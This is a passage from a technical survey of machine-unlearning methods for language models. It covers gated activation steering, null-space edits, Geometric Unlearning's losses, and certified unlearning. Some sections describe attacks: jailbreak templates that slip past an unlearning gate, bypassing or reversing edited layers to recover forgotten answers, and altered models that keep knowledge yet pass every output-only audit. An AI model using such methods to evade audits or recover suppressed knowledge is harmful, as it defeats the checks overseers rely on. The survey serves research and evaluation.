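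GRUN needs both forget and retain text, and it may be hard to tune. Conte Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) combined it with NPO in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* and got mostly gibberish from two small Llama models. Llama 3.1 8B stayed fluent but hardly forgot anything, although Ren and colleagues had reported almost complete forgetting with the same loss and a model of the same size.

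### A gate without training

Conte Turani and colleagues propose GUARD-IT, a method that needs no training. Before deployment, a separate small language model converts each forget text into an embedding, and an algorithm groups similar texts into clusters. For each cluster, the developer stores the average embedding and the average hidden state at one early layer of the main model, and also stores the average hidden state for retain text.

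The small model computes an embedding of the user's prompt and compares it with each cluster's average. The gate opens if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, reaches 0.55 for at least one cluster. The gate therefore detects topic similarity from the prompt alone, without testing whether the main model can answer correctly.

If the gate opens, GUARD-IT takes the average hidden state p of the matching clusters and subtracts its projection onto the retain average. Suppose p = (2, 2) and the retain average is (1, 0). The projection is (2, 0), which leaves v = (0, 2). GUARD-IT scales v to the typical length of a hidden state, say 5, and subtracts a fraction of it from the current hidden state. With a fraction of 0.2, the hidden state (3, 4) becomes (3, 3). GUARD-IT then rescales the result to the original length of 5, giving about (3.54,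 3.54). This changes only the direction, so later layers don't receive hidden states of unusual size. Unlike LUNAR, GUARD-IT pushes the state away from the topic without aiming for a refusal.

The gate was essential. When Conte Turani and colleagues steered every prompt with a single vector, the utility of a one-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.60 to zero. With the gate, it stayed at 0.60. On a score from 0 to 1 for how little the model remembers of two TOFU authors, the model rose from 0.07 to 0.68, compared with 0.62 for a retrained model. On WMDP computer security, GUARD-IT lowered Zephyr's accuracy from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point. Both results are slightly better than RMU's.

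Conte Turani and colleagues also report forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares an unlearned model's answer probabilities with those of a retrained model. A value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference. On the two smaller Llama models, GUARD-IT scored 0.77 and 0.92 when unlearning two authors, but only 0.001 and 0.004 when unlearning ten. Unlearning ten authors gives the test a larger sample, which makes differences easier to detect, so part of this drop comes from the test itself.

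In the attack tests, the gate opened for 86% of the forget questions, and for 74% when they were wrapped in jailbreak templates. The rest went to the unmodified model, which still had all its knowledge. The gate opened for 1% of unrelated prompts, so a lower threshold might catch more of the forget questions, though with more risk to neighbouring knowledge.

### The null-space constraint

Zhai and colleagues' method, Nullify, adds a correction α·M·h to the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens at each of ten middle layers. Here h is the hidden state of the prompt's last token at that layer, M is a matrix and α sets the strength. M·h should be close to zero for a retain prompt and close to a fixed vector r for a forget prompt, so Nullify doesn't use a separate gate to decide which prompts to correct.

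Nullify finds r by running the model on each forget question twice, once followed by the memorised answer and once by "I don't know". The vector r is the average hidden state at the end of the first version minus the average at the end of the second. Because α is negative (−2 in the main tests), the correction pushes the model away from the memorised answer and toward "I don't know". Nullify needs the memorised answers as well as the questions, so it is less suitable than LUNAR when nobody has a record of those answers.

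The null space of a set of hidden states consists of all directions perpendicular to them. If every retain state lies on the floor of a room and the forget states rise above it, the null space is the vertical direction. Nullify first projects a hidden state onto this direction, which keeps only its height. It then multiplies the result by a second matrix, fitted by regression, to get the correction. A retain state such as (2, 1, 0) projects to (0, 0, 0), so its correction is zero whatever the second matrix is. A forget state such as (2, 1, 3) projects to (0, 0, 3), which the second matrix turns into a vector close to r.

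Every forget prompt has the same target, so the solution simplifies to

M·h = (w·h) r

where w is a single direction in the null space. The number w·h is close to zero for the collected retain prompts and, if the fit is good, close to one for forget prompts. In effect, it is a gate that opens gradually. The null-space constraint controls how strongly Nullify steers each prompt, but it places no restriction on r, the direction of the push.

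Zhai and colleagues present this as protection by construction, but the protection is exact only if the retain states lie entirely within a smaller subspace. Real retain states do not, so Nullify uses the 75% of directions along which they extend least. In Llama-2-7B, the excluded quarter of the hidden space has 1,024 dimensions, presumably too few to fully contain the hidden states of the 3,600 or more questions in the retain part of TOFU. The correction for many retain prompts is therefore presumably small but not zero. A prompt outside the retain set is protected only to the extent that its hidden state resembles those of the prompts in it.

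The method still preserved other knowledge well in tests on Llama-2-7B. The last two rows show Nullify with one component removed, at the best steering strength for each version.

| Method | Forget quality, 10 authors | Model utility, 10 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Model utility, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
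| LUNAR | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Nullify | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Nullify without the null-space constraint | 0.27 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Nullify with a random r of the same length | 0.47 | 0.60 | – | – |

The last row is the most direct comparison of a meaningful direction with a random one, because nothing else differs. The meaningful direction doubles forget quality, although the random one also passes the usual threshold of 0.05. Li and colleagues found no such advantage with RMU, but they measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which doesn't measure whether a model's answers resemble those of a retrained model.

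Nullify leaked forgotten answers despite its high forget quality. When Zhai and colleagues asked plain questions about the forgotten authors, 25.3% of its outputs still contained the correct answer, compared with 97.5% before unlearning and 8.5% for the retrained model. Across six kinds of extraction prompts, Nullify and the retrained model both averaged 9.5%. But Nullify leaked more on four kinds, including prompts that specify how the reply should begin (22.2% against 8.7%), and much less on fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions (3.0% against 21.0%).

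### Weight edits and run-time interventions

Leaving the weights unchanged can be very useful to a company that runs a model on its own servers. If the company grants a deletion request by mistake, it can delete the corresponding vectors and recover the original behaviour. It can also adjust the strength of an intervention without retraining, and changes to the weights do not accumulate with each new request. Conte Turani and colleagues tested ten successive requests on two model sizes. GUARD-IT's combined score for forgetting and utility stayed at about 0.6, while eight of sixteen runs with weight-editing methods ended at zero.

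GUARD-IT, Nullify and GRUN leave the knowledge in the weights, so they offer no protection once the weights are public. Conte Turani and colleagues therefore recommend GUARD-IT only for models whose weights stay private. They add that the stored vectors also need protection because they come from the forget data. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that GRUN does not achieve true unlearning.

These methods are therefore in much the same position as an output filter. Conte Turani and colleagues see a difference, because GUARD-IT lowers the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, whereas a filter only hides the answer. They compared GUARD-IT with a version that used the same gate but added an instruction to refuse. Their one-billion-parameter model scored 0.13 for forgetting with the instruction and 0.68 with GUARD-IT. But with the instruction, its replies still overlapped heavily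 with the correct answers (0.80 out of 1). The model often seems to have ignored the instruction, so the comparison is weak evidence about a filter that works reliably.

A weight edit stays in place when someone copies the model, but it may suppress the knowledge without removing it. LUNAR changes only one matrix, so an attacker can try to bypass the edited layer. Shen and colleagues recommend editing several layers where this is a risk. With three edited layers in Llama2-7B, bypassing them raised the overlap with the forgotten answers from 0.007 to 0.117, partly through lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. Subtracting r from the hidden states recovered nothing in that model but raised the overlap from 0.012 to 0.160 in Qwen2-7B. Shen and colleagues suggest that training never reaches its target exactly, so subtracting r doesn't restore the original state. Anyone with the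 weights can also train the model further, which neither attack does.

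## Geometric Unlearning step by step

LUNAR still needs questions about the unwanted topic and a retain set. Geometric Unlearning, which Tan and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, needs only a name, some reference prompts, and prompts that another language model writes based on the name. It changes the weights so that hidden states near the name resemble those that precede a refusal or an answer such as "I'm not sure". *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method, despite its similar name.

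### What the end of a prompt reveals about the answer

The method assumes that a model's hidden states at the end of a prompt already contain something like a plan for the answer. If they do, a developer can redirect the plan without knowing what the answer would have been.

The main evidence comes from Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*. They stored the hidden states that eight models computed for a prompt, and trained small probes to predict properties of the answer that could not be determined from its first word. These included the number of steps in a solution, the animal that would appear in a story, and whether the model would choose the correct option after explaining its reasoning. The probes did better than chance on all six properties, including on prompts from other datasets, where they were less accurate. When asked to estimate the length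 of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes.

A probe may succeed only because it detects hard questions, which any model tends to get wrong. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) tested whether prompt length could explain a probe's success. The probe used the prompt's last token to predict whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass the tests. It ranked a random success above a random failure 88% of the time, compared with 66% for a classifier that used only prompt length. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length, the probe's figure was still 84%. However, the probe could be detecting difficulty from other features of the prompt.

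Geometric Unlearning depends in particular on a difference between the hidden states that lead to refusals and those that lead to other answers. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer or refuse. The probes were confident on about 15% of prompts in one dataset and 83% in another, and over 90% of these confident predictions were right. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, tested probes more strictly by comparing them with classifiers that used the question's wording, subject and expected difficulty, but no hidden states. The probe was better than the best classifier at predicting whether a model would refuse or answer wrongly, by 7.4 percentage points on Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 on Gemma 2 2B. Its lead of 2.2 points on Llama 3.2 3B was within the noise,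 but its lead on that model was much larger on two other sets of questions.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether models use the information that a probe can find. They gave models the first line of a rhyming couplet. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. They then replaced this state with one from a line with a different ending. At the best layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 63% of cases. The swap had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line.

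Direct evidence shows that the hidden state affects refusals, but it points to suppression rather than removal of knowledge. Kazei made every answer from Qwen3-1.7B open like a refusal by pushing the last hidden state in a suitable direction. Only about a third of these openings led to actual refusals, and forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing the hidden state, worked equally well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how an answer opens, not the knowledge behind it.

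### A fixed target from the reference prompts

The developer first runs the original model on the reference prompts and records the last token's hidden state in each chosen layer. The target has two parts, the average of these states (μ) and a subspace found by principal component analysis (PCA). PCA subtracts μ from every state and finds the direction along which the results vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Tan and colleagues use the first four directions to define the subspace. These covered 63% and 58% of the variation in the two layers they edited in Llama-2-7B. Both μ and the subspace stay fixed during training.

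The four directions PCA finds describe how the reference prompts differ from one another, perhaps in subject or wording, and need not be the ones that make the model refuse. Suppose the second coordinate of a hidden state is near 4 before a refusal and near 0 before an ordinary answer, and three reference prompts produce (1, 4), (3, 4) and (5, 4). Subtracting their average, (3, 4), leaves (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), which vary only along the first axis, so PCA picks that axis. The coordinate that distinguishes refusals from ordinary answers is the same in all three prompts, so it shows up in μ and not in the subspace.

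The hidden states from a small set of reference prompts will also look low-dimensional in any model. Once their average is subtracted, n states can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so the states from twenty prompts span at most 19 of the several thousand dimensions.

The algorithm computes a subspace only for the reference prompts, so it does not use Tan and colleagues' working assumption that knowledge about a person lies along a few directions.

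### Prompts around the name

The next step is to produce prompts that bring up the target. Tan and colleagues give GPT-5 the name with detailed instructions to write prompts of eight kinds:

- a request for a short profile
- a factual-looking question
- a task involving the person, such as writing or planning something
- a comparison with another invented person
- a snippet of dialogue
- a request to summarise a passage about the person
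- a request to paraphrase a sentence containing the name
- an indirect reference, such as "the person named" followed by the name

The first eight prompts are each of a different kind, and further prompts repeat the kinds in the same order. Every prompt must contain the name, and a fifth of them must contain it twice. Each must also mention an invented organisation, place, time or associate, so that the name appears in varied contexts. Tan and colleagues recommend 20 to 30 prompts per name.

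GPT-5 must keep the content clearly fictional or unverifiable and make no factual claims about the person, so the method avoids handling the information it is supposed to suppress. A developer who uses an outside service for this step still discloses the person's name. Each prompt comes with a placeholder answer such as "Not sure." None of the published loss formulas trains the model to write those words, so training pushes the model toward uncertainty through its hidden states.

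A drawback of the fictional framing is that a request to invent a biography may not produce the same hidden states as a plain question about where someone was born, which calls for the fact itself. The method relies on the training carrying over from fictional requests to plain questions. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that users may mention the person in contexts that the generated prompts do not cover. They also expect the method to work less well for diffuse topics, which no single name reliably brings up.

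### From a window of tokens to one vector

During training, the developer runs the model on the generated prompts and locates every occurrence of the name. Around each one, the algorithm takes a short window of tokens and averages their hidden states in each chosen layer. If the window Ω contains |Ω| tokens, the average z and the centred state z̃ are

z = (1/|Ω|) × sum of h(u) over all tokens u in Ω

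z̃ = z − μ

For instance, if the average over the window is (4, 2, 5) and μ is (1, 2, 1), the centred state is (3, 0, 4). The unlearning losses act on this vector. Since the losses depend only on the average, the hidden states of individual tokens can still differ widely.

The window only partly fits the premise. Research on answer plans mostly concerns the last token of the prompt, and μ also comes from last tokens, but the name can appear anywhere. When Ashok and May trained probes on every token of a set of multiple-choice questions, probes on the first quarter of the question predicted the model's eventual answer hardly better than chance, and accuracy jumped only at the final tokens. Tan and colleagues set the window to 8 tokens. It reaches the end of the question when the prompt ends with the name, as in "write a two-sentence bio for Nikolai Abilov", but may stop well short in other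 prompts.

The choice of layers makes the connection to the answer even less direct. Tan and colleagues apply the losses in the last two layers, because applying them in earlier layers hardly reduced how much of the forgotten text they could extract. A token's hidden state after the last layer is used only to predict the next token, so it doesn't affect the hidden states of later tokens. The state one layer earlier can affect them only through the last layer. Presumably, then, much of the effect on the answer comes from the changed weights, which process every token of the prompt, including the last.

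### The centroid-pull and fold-back losses

The centroid-pull loss is the squared length of the centred state, ‖z̃‖², averaged over all occurrences of the name and all chosen layers. It is zero when the window average equals μ. Like RMU and unlike LUNAR, it pulls every state on the unwanted topic toward one point, but this point is typical of refusals, whereas RMU's is random.

The fold-back loss uses the subspace. It splits the centred state into a part a that lies in the subspace and a part b perpendicular to it, so z̃ = a + b. It then reflects the state across the subspace, as a mirror on the floor would reflect an arrow rising from it. The reflection keeps a and reverses b, giving a − b. The loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the original state and its reflection:

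L_fold = 1 − cos(a + b, a − b)

A short calculation shows what this measures. Because a and b are perpendicular, a·b = 0, so the dot product of the two vectors is

(a + b)·(a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

Both vectors have the squared length ‖a‖² + ‖b‖², since reversing b does not change its length. The cosine is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

cos = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²) / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²)

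Subtracting this from one gives

L_fold = 2‖b‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖b‖²) = 2‖b‖² / ‖z̃‖²

The fold-back loss is thus twice the share of the centred state's squared length that lies outside the subspace. It ranges from 0, when the centred state lies entirely in the subspace, to 2, when the state is perpendicular to the subspace. In training, Tan and colleagues add a tiny constant to each length to avoid division by zero, so the identity then holds only approximately.

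If the centred state is (3, 0, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, then a = (3, 0, 0) and b = (0, 0, 4). The centroid loss is 9 + 16 = 25, and the fold-back loss is 2 × 16/25 = 1.28. The table shows how three changes to the state affect both losses.

| Change | Centred state | Centroid loss | Fold-back loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 4) | 25 | 1.28 |
| Halve the whole vector | (1.5, 0, 2) | 6.25 | 1.28 |
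| Halve only the part outside the subspace | (3, 0, 2) | 13 | 0.62 |
| Halve only the part inside the subspace | (1.5, 0, 4) | 18.25 | 1.75 |

The centroid loss controls how far the state is from the average reference state, μ, and the fold-back loss controls the direction of that deviation. Halving the whole vector brings the state much closer to μ but keeps the direction the same, so the fold-back loss does not change. The last row shows that the two losses can conflict. Shrinking only the inside part brings the state closer to μ, but it raises the fold-back loss because a larger share of the remaining deviation lies outside the subspace.

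The centroid loss would be enough if training could bring every state exactly to μ. In their conference slides, Tan and colleagues justify the fold-back loss by pointing out that training stops after a finite number of steps, so some deviation remains. The fold-back loss favours the kind of deviation that already occurs among the reference prompts.

As published, however, the fold-back loss is weak. The length of a loss's gradient with respect to the hidden state measures how strongly the loss pulls on that state. At (3, 0, 4), this length is 10 for the centroid loss and 0.38 for the fold-back loss. In general, for a centred state of length r, the centroid loss has a gradient of length 2r and the fold-back loss has one of length at most 2/r, so the centroid loss pulls at least r² times as hard. The two losses have equal weights, and hidden states in late layers tend to be long, so the fold-back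 loss should have little influence until the state is very close to μ.

The fold-back loss may matter more in practice because of how Tan and colleagues implement it. They explain in the appendix that they replace the reflection with two related terms. One aligns the direction of the centred state with that of its projection onto the subspace, and the other penalises the part outside the subspace. For (3, 0, 4), the cosine between the state and its projection (3, 0, 0) is 0.6, so a penalty of one minus the cosine would be 0.4. If the other term is the squared length of the outside part, it would be 16, and it would shrink to 4 if the whole vector were halved. The second term would therefore depend on length as well as direction, and its pull would be comparable to that of the centroid loss. This could explain why removing the fold-back loss weakened forgetting more than removing the centroid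 loss did.

### Keeping the rest of the model in place

With only these two losses, training could make the model respond to every name as it responds to a forbidden question. Two further losses keep its predictions close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. If the frozen copy assigns probabilities p to the possible next tokens and the trained model assigns q, then

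KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens of p × ln(p/q)

The divergence is zero when the frozen copy and the trained model give the same probabilities. If only two words are possible, and the frozen copy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 while the trained model gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19.

The background loss applies this comparison to the prompts about the target, but only to tokens outside the window. It discourages the model from changing how it processes the rest of a sentence that contains the name. The published formula also exempts the last token of the prompt, so this loss does not keep the first word of the answer close to what the original model would have written.

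The retain loss covers every token of a separate set of synthetic prompts about other people. GPT-5 writes these too, in the same number as the prompts about the target. Half are about people whose names resemble the target's, because training on one Nikolai could easily affect the model's answers about every other Nikolai. Each similar name must share the target's first name, last name, pattern of initials, or at least the first four letters of one part of the name. The other half are about people with clearly different names. The prompts cycle through six templates in a fixed order, including a two-sentence biography, a timeline, a question about occupation, and a passing mention in something unrelated, such as meeting notes.

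This retain set also needs no original data, because the names and the details about them are invented. It preserves the model's general way of responding to other names, but contains no facts about real people or subjects. The model therefore keeps neighbouring knowledge, such as what it knows about the target's colleagues, only if the protection for invented names extends to that knowledge.

The KL losses act on word probabilities, so Geometric Unlearning combines a representation-level method for forgetting with an output-level method for retaining. RMU and LUNAR, by contrast, hold the hidden states of retain text in place. The full objective adds the four losses:

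L = L_cent + L_fold + L_bg + L_ret

Tan and colleagues describe this as an equal weighting, although their settings list a weight of 0.5 for each of the first two losses. After training, the developer can discard the frozen copy, μ and the subspace. The unlearned model has the same architecture as before and runs without a gate or an added vector.

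## What can be proved without the data

Testing can show that an unlearned model fails to answer certain questions, but nobody can test every possible question. A mathematical guarantee, called a certificate, would cover them all. RMU, LUNAR, Geometric Unlearning and their variants have no certificate. Without the original training data, researchers have proved guarantees only for simple image classifiers, and those proofs depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

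### What a certificate says

Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights, so the same data can produce many different models. A certificate therefore compares two probability distributions over models. Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data*, use a standard definition, which in slightly shortened form requires that for every set T of possible models

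Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(R), ∅) ∈ T] + δ

and that the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. A(D) is the model trained on all the data, and A(R) is the model retrained on the retain set R alone. U is the unlearning procedure, which has to forget F on the left and nothing (∅) on the right. The numbers ε and δ set how far the two distributions may differ. If both are zero, the distributions are identical.

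Suppose T is the set of models that recite a certain phone number, and 1% of retrained models do so. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, at most about 1.2% of unlearned models may recite it (1.105 × 1% + 0.1%).

A certified model may still do whatever a retrained model would do, including infer deleted information from other data. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) cites language models that could still infer much about the Harry Potter novels after unlearning them.

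Certified methods usually work in two steps. They first move the weights close to those of a retrained model, with a proof that the remaining distance is at most some number Δ. Then they add random noise to every weight to hide the difference. For normally distributed noise, the standard deviation is

σ = (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, this gives σ ≈ 4.8Δ. Noise makes the model less accurate, so the certificate is useful only if Δ is small. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) shows that less noise is enough when the calculation accounts for the particular retain set, but a developer without that data can hardly benefit from this result.

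### Image classifiers without their training images

Unlearning without any training data began with image classifiers. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) considers a developer who has a trained network and the name of a class to forget, but no images. Its more successful method trains a new network on artificial images. A generator is trained to produce images on which the two networks' outputs differ most, and the new network is trained to match the original's outputs. A filter discards any image that the original network gives a probability of 1% or more of belonging to the unwanted class.

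On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the new network never recognised the forgotten class. Accuracy on the other classes fell from 84.1% in the original network to 82.0% in the new one. With a different network design, it fell from 84.8% to 56.8%.

The method comes with no proof, and its filter can let through information about the forgotten class. In one test, the new network began to recognise that class after about 250 rounds of training. Chundawat and colleagues reported results from the saved copy that did best on the other classes while scoring zero on the forgotten one. They needed real images to identify that copy, so a developer without data would not know when to stop training.

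Ahmed, Basaran and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning*, assume that the developer still has the images to forget but not the rest. They obtain a mathematical bound for linear classifiers, which score each class by a weighted sum of an image's features. With a suitable loss, such a classifier has a single best set of weights. Deleting examples moves this optimum, and a Newton step estimates where it goes:

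w_new = w + H⁻¹g

Here w denotes the current weights, and g is the gradient of the loss on the forget set. H is the Hessian of the loss on the retain set, a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.

For example, the number w that minimises ½ × the sum of squared distances to 1, 2, 3 and 6 is their average, 3. The step that forgets the 6 uses g = 3 − 6 = −3 and H = 3, since each remaining number contributes 1 to H. It gives 3 − 3/3 = 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. The gradient g requires only the forgotten number, but the Hessian H depends on the numbers that remain.

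Ahmed and colleagues estimate the missing Hessian by shifting the weights slightly in many random directions and recording how the loss changes. They can measure this change only on the forget set, and assume it would be similar on the retain set. This assumption is plausible when the forget set consists of images picked at random, as in their tests, but less so when it consists of all the photos of one person.

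On CIFAR-10, the method matched a retrained classifier when forgetting 5% of the images. At 10%, its test accuracy was 70%, compared with 72% after retraining, and at 15% it was 59%, compared with 73%. The theorem bounds the gradient that remains on the retain set, which would be zero after retraining. The bound depends on how much the loss changes differ between the forget and retain sets, which nobody can measure without the retain set.

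### A certificate based on surrogate data

Basaran and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Ahmed's, fill this gap with a surrogate dataset, a collection of similar examples from another source. The developer also needs the forget set and the number of original training examples. The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute the average Hessian on the surrogate data, H_S, and on the forget set, H_F. With n original examples, of which m must go, estimate the retain Hessian as H = (nH_S − mH_F)/(n − m).
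2. Take the Newton step w_new = w + (m/(n − m)) × H⁻¹g, where g is now the average gradient on the forget set.
3. Calculate an upper bound Δ on the distance between these weights and the retrained ones.
4. Add noise in proportion to Δ.

The bound Δ has two parts. One covers the error that a Newton step makes even with the right data. The other covers the error from using the surrogate. If the surrogate and the original dataset are equally large, this second part is

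2mnβ × TV × ‖g‖ / (nα − mβ)²

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions from which the two datasets were drawn. It is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, and ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The constants α and β are the lowest and highest curvature the loss can have. If the developer deletes a tenth of the data and α = 0.5, β = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, the expression equals 1.25 × TV. Doubling the TV between the surrogate and the original then doubles the amount added to Δ.

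The proof assumes that α is above zero, so that the loss has a single minimum, and that training reached it. It also requires limits on how fast the loss and its curvature change as the weights move. The last condition, that nα exceeds mβ, restricts how much the developer can delete.

In the first experiment, Basaran and colleagues drew 15,000 artificial data points with 50 coordinates each and deleted a tenth of them. The bound Δ was 0.02 when the method used statistics of the original data and between 0.23 and 0.41 when it used surrogates, so the noise had to be 12 to 20 times as large with surrogates. Test accuracy was still about 72%, the same as after retraining.

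They then trained linear classifiers on features from a fixed, pretrained network, using three photo collections. For photos of dog breeds, accuracy on the forgotten images fell from 84.6% to 73.6%, compared with 75.6% after retraining. The method's results were also close to those of retraining when they trained a classifier on one collection of handwritten digits and used another as the surrogate.

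These experiments do not show that a classifier can stay accurate under a meaningful certificate, because Basaran and colleagues set δ to 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the inequality then holds for any two models, even if the unlearned model has forgotten nothing. They give ε as 5e^3, presumably 5,000. With these values the noise is about Δ/7,500. The stricter setting used above (ε = 1, δ = 0.00001) would require about 36,000 times as much noise.

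They also chose the constants in the bound instead of deriving them from the loss. Their lowest curvature, α = 1.01, is higher than their highest, β = 1, which is impossible for any loss function. They acknowledge that the noise may not meet the exact theoretical requirements. The theorem still holds, as they argue, but the classifiers they tested have no valid certificate.

Someone without the original data also cannot measure TV. Basaran and colleagues estimate a related quantity by training a second classifier on the surrogate data, comparing its predictions with the original's, and generating artificial inputs from the original classifier. In the first experiment, the estimates of Δ were close to the values calculated from the known distributions (in one case, 0.21 instead of 0.23). But a certificate requires an upper bound, and an estimate that is even slightly too low is not one.

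### Why the proof does not extend to language models

A language model's loss has no single minimum, and training normally stops before reaching one. The gradients on the forget and retain sets therefore may not cancel out, so the Newton step may not lead toward a retrained model. The Hessian is also far too large, with 49 quintillion entries for a model with seven billion weights. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning*, avoid this matrix by storing a vector for each training example, but a developer has to compute those vectors while the data is still available. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, conclude that existing guarantees "do not transfer to full-parameter language models".

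*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) examines two of the newer certified methods that do not need a loss with a single minimum. Noisy fine-tuning limits the size of the weights and then continues training on the retain set with added noise. Rewind-to-delete resumes training from an earlier saved copy of the model, without the forget set. Both methods train on the retain set, so a developer who has lost it cannot use them.

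*Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) explains another drawback of guarantees that hold for every starting model. If a certain number of noisy training steps gave indistinguishable results from any starting point, they would also turn random weights into a good model. Retraining would then take no more steps than unlearning. Such a guarantee therefore cannot ensure both good accuracy and fewer steps than retraining. Experiments with certified methods also remain small. The largest network in the main comparison of *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) is ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights.

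*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proves that a developer who keeps a compact record during training can later predict how the model would have behaved without certain examples. The prediction doesn't require the remaining data, and its error can be made as small as the developer likes, although halving the error takes roughly four times the storage. The proof assumes that small changes in the training data have limited effects on the model's behaviour, an assumption Gunn tested only on a minimal language model. The method predicts a retrained model's answers but does not produce that model, and it cannot be used on models whose developers kept no such record.

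Certificates also concern the distribution of a model's weights, while representation-level methods control its hidden states. If the distribution of the weights is close to that of retrained models, so is the distribution of everything computed from the weights, including hidden states and answers. Similar hidden states do not guarantee similar weights, because hidden states can match their targets on every training prompt while the weights still contain the knowledge and the model reveals it in response to another prompt. The targets (a random point, or the typical state before a refusal) also differ from the hidden states that a retrained model would produce.

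*The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes a looser form of certification, which compares a chosen measurement of the unlearned and retrained models instead of their weights. That measurement could be a hidden state. But the comparison would still need a retrained model, and it would not show whether the two models differ on other measurements.

The mathematical results for representation-level methods are narrower. The derivation for Adaptive RMU describes the logits under an assumption about noise, and the fold-back identity describes the geometry of one loss. Nullify's null-space constraint is about protecting other knowledge and doesn't prove that the model has forgotten anything.

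### Why the order of training matters

Developers usually train language models in stages, and two models that went through the same stages in different orders have different weights. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) prove that an unlearning method that uses only gradients on the forget set, such as gradient ascent or NPO, cannot in general make both models behave like the same retrained model if it is applied without knowledge of the order.

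Their theorem covers gradient ascent on linear regression with more weights than data points. The gradient of a squared error is linear in the weights, so subtracting one model's update from the other's cancels the correct answers. If d is the difference between the two sets of weights, each step changes it to

d_new = (I + (2η/k)XᵀX) d

where X contains the k forget examples, η is the step size and I is the identity matrix. The part of d perpendicular to all the forget examples stays the same, and the rest grows at every step. If it starts at 0.01 and grows by 10% per step, it exceeds 1 after 50 steps. Eventually the two models' predictions are so far apart that at most one of them can be close to the retrained model.

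Practitioners stop gradient ascent early to avoid ruining the model, so Yu and colleagues tested whether the divergence appears within a few steps. They trained five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages. Three stages always came in the same order, while the remaining stage, training on refusals to unsafe questions, came first, second, third or last. Without the refusals, all four versions of a model would have had the same training, so they share one retraining target.

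The researchers then made the models unlearn the refusals. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the model had learned refusals first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. For some models, the effect of unlearning on accuracy in a mathematics test varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the training order. Yu and colleagues did not compare the results with a retrained model, but models that differ this much cannot all match the same retrained model.

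The training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a separate test, a model learned two wordings of the same unsafe answer and was then made to unlearn one. The other wording also became unlikely under two of the six training orders.

Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retain data, so their theorem does not formally cover RMU, LUNAR or Geometric Unlearning. The problem may still affect these methods. Geometric Unlearning, for example, keeps the model close to its original state, which would tend to preserve any differences that training order caused.

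### Judging forgetting without a retrained model

Even without a certificate, a developer wants to know whether a model has forgotten enough. Yang and Yeung prove that a developer sometimes cannot determine this from the available measurements. They consider a developer who compares the model's error on the forgotten facts with its error on similar facts it never learned. Suppose two cases produce identical measurements, but the retained data implies the forgotten fact in only one of them. In that case, a model retrained on the retained data would still partly learn the fact, so the right amount of forgetting is different. Any rule based on the measurements gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one.

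TOFU was such a case. A model retrained without the forgotten authors predicted the answers about them fairly well, with an error of about 0.5 to 2, because it could infer much from the style of the other answers. On similar new questions, the error was about 8. No unlearned model came near that level, so the test rejected all 16 candidates in each of three runs.

Yang and Yeung also tried to fool their tests. They taught invented facts to nine small language models, five times each, then lowered by a fixed amount the scores of the answers the models were meant to forget. This left the knowledge intact, but in 12 of the 45 cases the altered model passed every test that used only its outputs.

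## Controlled tests of Geometric Unlearning

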